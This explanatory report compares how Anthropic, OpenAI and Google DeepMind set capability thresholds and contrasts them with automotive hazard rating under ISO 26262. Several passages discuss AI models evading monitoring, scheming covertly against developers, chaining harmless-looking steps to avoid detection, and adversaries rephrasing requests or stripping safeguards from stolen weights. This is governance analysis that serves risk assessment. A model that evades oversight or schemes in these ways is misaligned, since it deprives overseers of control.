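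*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of at least twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA. METR found that eight of the policies include conditions for halting development and seven include commitments on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include both, but the three companies set quite different thresholds.

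### From a danger to a test

Developers start with a harm and work backwards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of those paths.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An AI ability must plausibly lead to that harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The outcome must be one that nobody could have achieved with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that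 improves itself met the conditions, but persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked before, did not.

Nobody can test a weapons threshold directly, since that would mean watching a novice build a weapon. OpenAI instead divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and gives the model questions and tasks from each, such as fixing a failed laboratory step. Before testing, OpenAI sets the score that will suggest the model may have reached the threshold.

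Testers also use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to prompt or equip the model. In October 2024, Anthropic recorded in its log of policy changes that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, but it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities was low (Anthropic, 2026).

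High scores aren't conclusive either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a threshold but cannot establish that a model has reached it. A model might answer every troubleshooting question and still be little help to a novice in a real laboratory. So a group of senior OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores together with expert assessments and outside evaluations, then makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

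When the evidence doesn't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the cautious choice is to assume it has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI reports that it has done the same when it could not rule out that a model had crossed one.

### Anthropic's safety levels and what replaced them

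Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in September 2023. The abbreviation resembles ASIL, but Anthropic modeled its levels on biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, so each ASL is a set of precautions. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, ASL-2 was the baseline for all of the company's models. It included usage rules, training against harmful answers, and security that would probably stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 called for protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by attackers other than states.

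A model needed the next package once it reached a capability threshold. The CBRN-3 threshold, which required ASL-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-4 was the ability to substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, but had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would contain. Two further thresholds, for AI research, were the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

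The entry-level researcher threshold soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but no longer ties them to numbered levels. Instead, a developer whose models cross a threshold should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. ASL-3 is still the name for a set of protections that Anthropic already has and promises to maintain or improve.

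Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace, and it doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The worry about competition is reasonable, but the change makes crossing a threshold less consequential.

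Two of the four thresholds in version 3.0 concern weapons. Anthropic labels them CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological:

- CB-1 covers known types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers novel weapons. In the February wording, a model reaches it if it can significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to produce weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

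Unlike the 2025 thresholds, the current ones leave out radiological and nuclear weapons and refer to a team with experts instead of a state programme. Their definitions also mention the scale of the damage, which works as a crude severity rating within the threshold.

The other two thresholds concern AI that could sabotage important work and AI that automates research. The sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. For research, Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

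Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers, which differ if progress also depends on computing power. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI. It also stated explicitly that it could pause development whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's regular risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, effective from 26 May, revised the February definition of the CB-2 threshold to match the feared scenario more closely.

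### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if they open a new route with no ready precedent. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical.

OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole production of a biological threat without a person. The 2021 baseline is fixed because, if OpenAI compared each model with the best AI already on the market, a series of small improvements could add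 up to a very dangerous capability without any one model crossing the threshold.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a high-level goal.

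OpenAI also had Low and Medium levels until April 2025, when it dropped them because they played no part in its work. Carmakers, by contrast, record a QM rating, which leaves evidence that an engineer considered the hazard.

### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Most areas have a single CCL. A model reaches the cyberattack CCL if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI.

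Google's definition depends on expected harm, which no test can measure directly. An evaluator has to estimate who would use the model, how much it would help them and how bad the attacks would be. OpenAI's Critical definition describes something a model can do, which is easier to check, though "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. Google's wording is closer to what people care about and to the severity and probability that make up a risk, but two evaluators could more easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

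Google also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This is sometimes justified because tests can become too easy as models improve, but Google needs a good reason each time.

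Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. One level concerns CBRN weapons and another concerns stealth. A model reaches the stealth level when it can understand its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. A model can therefore reach this level without anyone showing that it would do so.

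### Three companies, three sets of lines

The main thresholds are below, with Anthropic's as they stood in version 3.0.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices | CBRN level 1: help to low- or medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Novel weapons | CB-2: significant help to, for example, expert-backed teams | Critical: enables an expert to create a new threat, or produces a biological threat without people | No separate level |
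| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Cyber level 1 |
| Faster AI research | Doubles the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Acceleration level: progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation level: replaces any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

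The rows on research show that thresholds vary by company. A model that tripled the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold. It would not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical, which requires a fivefold acceleration sustained over several months, though OpenAI might still rate it Critical as a superhuman research agent. Whether it reached Google's acceleration level would depend on what "substantially" means. The companies differ even more on cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them in 2025 as a danger to keep assessing but gave them no threshold in version 3.0, and its log of changes up to May 2026 records no addition. Two carmakers can also rate the same hazard differently, but they use the same table to convert their ratings into an integrity level.

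On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits that developers would cross only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would be easier to compare across companies than the ability to help a novice with a pathogen, but it measures general ability rather than any particular danger. That makes it more like the EU's training-computation threshold than like High or Critical.

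### Risk tiers for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define risk tiers for each systemic risk. Developers define the tiers mainly by measurable model capabilities and use them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code names four risks that developers must always consider (cyber offense, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) but leaves developers to set the tiers.

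OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers for three of the four risks. It serves as the company's public summary under the Code and as its framework under a California law on frontier AI.

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Help equal to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods | Lets small organizations scale up attacks by automating them | The same abilities as Critical |
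| CBRN weapons | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Helps novices make known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a new threat, or produces a biological one without people |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers yet | | |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only when prompted in narrow tests | Works like an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion |

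The upper two tiers for cyber offense and weapons in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical almost word for word. This is a little odd, because the two documents define the harm to avoid very differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, roughly the scale of a bad industrial accident. If OpenAI derived its thresholds from the size of the harm, a much lower limit should produce a lower threshold somewhere. Perhaps any model that could help cause 50 deaths in these ways could also help cause thousands, but OpenAI doesn't argue this. Its thresholds seem to follow recognizable steps in ability, such as the step from helping novices to helping experts.

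Loss of control is harder to divide into steps. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself. Tier 2 combines expert-level work with evasion of monitoring, and its description leaves unclear where to put a model that has only one of these abilities. An engineer can look up a combination of high exposure and low severity in the ASIL table, but OpenAI has no such table for a model with uneven abilities and has to use judgment.

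OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation because it considers the field too young. It also thinks monitoring after release would be more useful than testing beforehand, since influence campaigns are easier to detect in use than in a laboratory. The company removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025 but had to address manipulation again because the Code requires it. Developers that choose their own list of dangers can leave out the ones they find hard to measure.

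### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical in cybersecurity. Its predecessors had reached High at most. On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Although it had not established that Astra met the definition, OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls.

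Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence, which it described on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Some parts of this evidence are more relevant to the definition than others.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. A perfect score on a public test may mean that the model saw the answers during training, so OpenAI built its own version with 20 serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On these, Astra took control of the target far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. This was better evidence of skill, but it still mostly concerned flaws that people had already found, while the Critical definition is about unknown ones. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities,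 which the test did not require.

The expert-led assessments came closer to the definition. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several vulnerabilities in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

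The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and to no human intervention. The announcement describes one browser and one operating system, and in it OpenAI says the model can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than no human intervention. The published evidence therefore supports the rating without quite matching its wording. Going from two systems to many is an inference, though a sensible one, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. However, a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used the same gap to argue for High, and nothing in the definition would have clearly proved it wrong.

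In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. By then, the company was rewriting the framework that contains the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Likeness and difference to an ASIL

Astra's rating resembles an ASIL in that OpenAI assigned it before counting the safeguards. The company reported exploit test results for a version with the special access it gives to cyber defenders, not the version for ordinary customers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also far more likely than Sol to stay within the limits its operators had set. These results did not lower its rating, and OpenAI gave Astra, which it calls its best-aligned model so far, the highest cyber level it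 has ever assigned.

AI developers rate a model without its safeguards for the same reason that carmakers ignore a backup brake circuit when they rate a hazard. If a model's refusals could bring it down from Critical to High, the developer could use them to escape the requirement for strong refusals. Google makes the distinction explicit by assessing "inherent risk" without safeguards and "residual risk" with them. AI developers have a further reason, because their safeguards, unlike a backup brake circuit, face adversaries who want to remove them. Google notes that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove the safeguards built into it.

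AI developers, however, rate a model's abilities, whereas an ASIL is assigned to a hazardous event. The loss of brakes can therefore be rated D on a fast road and A while parking, but Astra has one cyber level whether it runs in a sealed laboratory or helps a bank check its own software. That level also covers behaviour that isn't a malfunction, such as writing a working exploit when a user asks for one. OpenAI uses the model's cyber ability as a proxy for risk.

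Developers generally consider how a model will be used only after assessing its capabilities, when they decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google, for instance, considers that a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is an exception because it depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what the system can access. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold when it helps train its successor inside an AI company, but not when it works in a customer's spreadsheet.

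## Deciding what to rate and listing its hazards

Carmakers rate a function of a vehicle, the EU AI Act mostly sorts systems by their stated use, and OpenAI rates models. Anyone who designs a tiering scheme has to choose what to rate early, because raters will only look for hazards of the thing they are rating.

### Four things a scheme can rate

| Unit | What a rating of it shows | What it hides |
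|---|---|---|
| A vehicle function | How one malfunction could hurt people in a given situation | Harm without a malfunction, and functions that are unsafe only in combination |
| An AI system in a stated use | Whom the system affects and which decisions it influences | Uses that nobody stated, and how good or capable the model inside is |
| A model | Abilities that go with the model into every product | What users, access, tools and oversight add or take away |
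| A model with its tools and deployment | What the whole arrangement can do and who could stop it | Other deployments of the same model, and any change made after the rating |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much a deployment can include besides the model. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share. The six outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in that argument meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They wrote their own description of a typical deployment, with eleven components, including the software that plans the model's steps, the gateway to its tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve its work. Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

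The other ten can make up for what the model lacks. A model that knows little about its surroundings may learn about them from the instructions, files and past sessions it receives. It also needs less stealth if it can chain many steps that each look harmless. Sometimes severe harm requires only access and no special ability. The reviewers' examples involve no AI. Software at the trading firm Knight Capital would have been in the lowest tier of a scheme that rated abilities, but in 2012 a faulty release of it sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

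The reviewers also tried to judge how critical the system was by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity was high, since Google DeepMind's concern was severe harm. But exposure depended on what the company meant by "internal deployment", which could be a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Search and Android. The reviewers concluded only that the combination suggested high criticality. Outsiders may not have the description of a deployment that they need to rate it.

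*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how a model's test results change when software called a scaffold organises its work. The study tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, once directly and once in each of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. But on questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

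Part of this is a measurement effect. When the scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options. Gringras found that switching from multiple-choice to open questions changes scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, even without a scaffold. The benchmarks also cover ordinary faults such as bias and needless refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Still, nobody could have predicted from the bare models' scores which models would get worse, and Gringras reasonably concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

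### Why a car's hazard list can be nearly complete

Engineers can derive most of a vehicle function's hazards by applying guidewords to its specification. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) lists eight: no, unintended, early, late, more, less, inverted and intermittent. Some don't fit every function; "more", for example, doesn't apply to a function that is only ever on or off.

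This limits the work, though it is still tedious. If a steering system has three functions, eight guidewords yield at most 24 malfunctions, and pairing those with 200 driving situations gives at most 4,800 combinations to check.

*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) explains that ISO 26262 also requires engineers to describe hazards at the level of the vehicle. A controller can have many faults, but a car can go wrong in only a limited number of ways. It can speed up, slow down or turn when it shouldn't, or fail to when it should. A fault engineers overlook will therefore often lead to a hazard already on their list. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly suggests that a complete list of accident types may be relatively easy to justify, while hazards that arise from a system's functions depend more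 on the particular system and its mission.

The driving situations are familiar too. They should cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but both happen on roads that engineers know well.

The method works less well when there is no driver. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analysed an automated vehicle with a narrow job, shielding road workers on the hard shoulder of a motorway. They found that the usual methods did not suit automated vehicles, even those with limited functions, because driving situations are too many and varied, so they devised another. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) adds that ISO 26262's definition of an operational situation is too vague for automated driving. In an ordinary car, gaps in the list of situations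 probably matter less because the driver can handle situations that were not listed.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

Guidewords find departures from a specification, which is enough for ISO 26262, but some hazards involve no departure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, traces these to "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in the performance of the parts or in the specification. For example, a camera may work as designed but miss a pedestrian in fog, or the specification may not cover what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light.

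Applying guidewords to a specification cannot reveal something its writers never thought of, so ISO 21448 does not rely on a complete list of hazards. It includes scenarios that are unknown and unsafe, which engineers call "area 3". According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a developer must show that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable, for instance by exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period, and must then monitor the vehicles in use.

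Suppose that hazardous events occur at random with probability *p* per kilometre. The chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To support a limit of one event per million kilometres with 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive about three million kilometres without an event. Engineers can use this method without knowing what the unlisted hazards are, but the test driving has to resemble the driving that customers will later do.

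Simulation can find area 3 scenarios faster. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how AI can generate layouts of obstacles, run them in a simulator and flag any in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. Each flagged layout becomes a known hazard, but nobody can tell from the number found how many are left.

### A hands-off driving feature with no ASIL

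*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) shows how a component can be rated QM and still contribute to a hazard. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, though they must keep supervising the car. AI perception software uses the car's sensors to decide whether the road is suitable. The car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, and the software wrongly places it on the motorway. The driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving, the car computes a wrong path, and it leaves its lane and hits something.

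The ISO 26262 analysis rated unintended activation of the feature S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and so give QM. It also noted that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. The ISO 21448 analysis gave the same S2 and C2 ratings, but that standard required an assessment of the remaining risk, despite the low exposure, because severity and controllability were both above zero. All 18 QM cells in the ASIL table meet the same condition, so a QM rating never settles whether a hazard caused by an insufficiency needs attention.

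This worked example assumes that the remaining risk is too high and therefore requires several different kinds of sensor to confirm where the car is. The QM rating was also arguably too lenient. A driver who has let go of the wheel, believing the car is on a motorway, may well be slow to recover, which could justify a C3 rating and so produce ASIL A. A stricter rating would have led to more careful development to prevent software faults, but a fault-free perception model can still misjudge a road it has rarely seen.

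AI components are especially prone to this because they learn their behaviour from data. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), therefore covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors in AI elements or by their insufficient outputs. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend a full ISO 21448 analysis for every AI perception component, including those rated QM, and applying ISO/PAS 8800 wherever that analysis finds a hazard.

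### Where the method breaks for general-purpose AI

A chatbot's function is roughly to answer the user's request, so the guidewords yield a missing, late, overlong or unrequested answer. None of these is the hazard that the developers' weapons and cyberattack thresholds address, which is a timely, correct and complete answer to somebody who wants to do harm. "Inverted" might yield a false answer, but whether that matters depends on whether the answer concerns a film or a drug dose, and the specification doesn't include that information.

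*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats a statement of intended use as a key part of setting the scope, as existing risk standards do. It argues that for frontier AI, decision-makers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Techniques such as guidewords and failure mode analysis were designed for bounded, deterministic systems and are harder to apply to general-purpose models.

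The intended use of a brake also stays the same after the car leaves the factory. If a carmaker alters a system, ISO 26262 sets out which parts of the safety work to repeat. But a general-purpose model can gain abilities when a customer connects it to a new tool, trains it further on specialist data or finds a better way to prompt it, and the developer may never hear about it. Ziosi and colleagues add that many harms appear only after another company has built the model into a product and the product is widely used, by which time the original hazard list may be months old.

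The automotive standards largely avoid the separate problem of adversaries. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who misunderstands a feature, but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". The final draft, as reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The Swedish edition, ISO's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten* (2022), also excludes cybersecurity threats. These exclusions do little harm for cars because separate rules can deal with hackers, but an AI scheme with the same exclusions would leave out most of what the developers' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks cover.

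An adversary also undermines the statistical argument from fleet testing. Three million uneventful kilometres are informative because ordinary drivers run into rare situations more or less by chance. Somebody who wants a model to explain how to culture a pathogen will try different phrasings until one works, then keep using it. Millions of harmless conversations provide little evidence of how long that search will take.

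AI developers also cannot rely on past incidents the way carmakers rely on driving statistics. Ziosi and colleagues note that incident databases depend heavily on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent publicized events, and that they cannot include kinds of harm that have not yet happened.

### Khlaaf's case for an operating envelope

One response is to define a bounded use for an AI system, like that of a vehicle function. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving. This domain describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, such as motorways in clear weather. A car that is safe within its domain may be unsafe on city streets, which its assessment does not cover.

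Khlaaf starts from the definition of a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. Assessors can rate a hazard's severity and probability only if they know where a system operates and whom it affects. General-purpose models have no such description, and they have so many possible applications that their risk is "intractable" to evaluate. Other industries don't attempt anything comparable. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard exists for certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf concludes that AI assessors should define an operating envelope and assess each intended use separately, rather than wait until they can evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

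She describes the envelope in five categories:

- the application or domain, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including users, data subjects and those who label data
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system or its surroundings through which a hazard arises, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- the assets at stake, such as money, data or staff

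Assessors go through all the categories and ask what hazards their combinations produce. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups. The domain is health, the protected characteristic is race, the vector is training data, and the hazard is a missed cancer in a patient with darker skin. This method improves on guidewords because it can identify a hazard even when the classifier works exactly as specified. Khlaaf objects to safety definitions based only on whether an AI system does what its designers intended, since the intention itself can cause harm. She treats estimating likelihood as outside the paper's scope.

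A general-purpose assistant answers homework questions, drafts contracts, debugs code and discusses symptoms, so its assessors would have many categories to combine. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 domains, eight kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which make 2,584 combinations before the assessors add vectors and assets. Most combinations would yield no hazards, but she wants assessors to consider every category, even those they don't see as a source of risk. A large company could probably manage this, and 17 assessments, one per domain, is not excessive for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

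It is harder to keep an assistant within its intended uses. A carmaker can disable hands-off driving except on motorways, though in the Qualcomm example the car misjudges where it is. An assistant that excludes medical advice has to recognise medical questions from text alone. It may miss a worried parent's question that never mentions illness, and an adversary can disguise a request as fiction or schoolwork. With a filter strict enough to work, the product is no longer a general-purpose assistant.

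Khlaaf could fairly answer that if a company cannot say where its product works safely, it has no basis for calling the product safe, and a narrower product may be the right outcome. I think this holds for hospitals, banks and power companies that buy a model for a specific job, because they can define the job, limit the tools and train the staff.

Rating a model only by its documented use is less convincing for the hazards behind the developers' thresholds. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, documentation that limits it to customer service doesn't remove that ability. A thief who copies the model's weights won't follow the limit, so somebody still has to rate the model itself.

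### Working without a complete list

Developers and regulators need a way to proceed even if no envelope holds. Many use representative scenarios, describing a few plausible routes to severe harm in detail and testing the model or its safeguards against each. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case brainstormed scenarios as a group, and these showed that the company had not properly supported its assumption that a model needs great stealth to do severe harm. Scenarios also make it easier to assign a severity and a likelihood, which is why some proposals build tiers on them. But unlike driving situations, which come from a catalogue with known frequencies, the possible AI scenarios have never been counted, so ten of them could cover most of the danger or very little of it.

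A taxonomy, or structured list of risks, helps people avoid overlooking risks that others have already identified. Several large taxonomies also give developers, regulators and outside testers a shared vocabulary. Ziosi and colleagues report the warning that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness when no empirical data support it. The better ones disclaim completeness. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) sorts AI safety problems into five layers and states that the layers don't exhaust the relevant concerns. Khlaaf adds that a general catalogue doesn't show how a harm would arise in a particular system or how probable it would be. From an entry such as "discrimination", the maker of a skin cancer classifier would know to look for a problem, but not to look in the training data.

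Rating each application separately is the closest match to automotive practice. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) assigns a risk level to each use of a language model in an engineering firm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates types of deployment instead. It rates a public chatbot without tools as medium, because many people use it but it can do little outside the conversation. It rates a model fine-tuned for a particular domain as medium-high, because its training data is private and fine-tuning can weaken its safety behaviour. The same underlying model could be used in both types of deployment.

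Rating each application separately misses the risks they share. If a thousand products run on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them at once, even though each may deserve a modest rating on its own. Separate ratings also miss uses that nobody submits for rating, including the private use of a stolen or freely downloadable model.

These gaps suggest rating both the model and its applications. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which assessors first look for severe problems in a language model without regard to its use, then examine the specific application, with its users, data and procedures, to judge the operational risk. In the first step, assessors would identify a model's ability to write working exploits, and in the second, its access to a hospital's patient records.

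The arrangement depends on developers and their customers sharing information. A hospital needs to know what the model can do, and the developer needs to know that the hospital has connected it to the system that orders drugs. Carmakers and their suppliers work from a written definition of the item. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list a system's dependencies or to assign responsibility for the interfaces between its parts, which leaves blind spots where one company's product connects to another's.

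## Rating severity and likelihood

After listing hazards, raters judge how bad each one would be and how often it could arise. Carmakers rate severity on a short injury scale and estimate likelihood from statistics on how people drive. AI raters need a longer scale, because the harm can be far larger than a crash or involve no injury at all, and they lack most of the comparable statistics.

### Harms that S3 cannot rank

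Under ISO 26262, a fault that could kill the driver and one that could kill a family of five both get the top severity class, S3. This is tolerable for cars because one vehicle can hurt only a limited number of people. On the same scale, a chatbot that gets one patient's drug dose wrong and a model that helps somebody start a pandemic would both be rated S3.

OpenAI's two frameworks start at a higher severity, one at more than 50 deaths and the other at thousands. OpenAI chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. At the top of the range, the *Preparedness Framework* warns that a new pathogen could kill millions.

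An AI scale therefore has to distinguish one death from 50, from thousands and from millions. In the ASIL table, a step in exposure is worth roughly a factor of ten. If raters added a severity class for every tenfold rise in deaths, a million deaths would be S9, six classes above S3. The sum of the ratings would then exceed 10, the score for level D, even in the rarest situation and with the easiest control, so likelihood would never matter for the largest harms. If the severity scale gains six classes, the likelihood scale needs more classes too, for events expected once in a thousand years or once in a million.

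| Kind of harm | ISO 26262 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | S1 to S3 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 deaths in one incident |
| Economic damage | Not rated | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion in one incident |
| Harm to rights | Not rated | Not in the definition | Not among the four named risks |
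| Harm to information and elections | Not rated | Persuasion left out in 2025 | A named risk, with no figure or tier |

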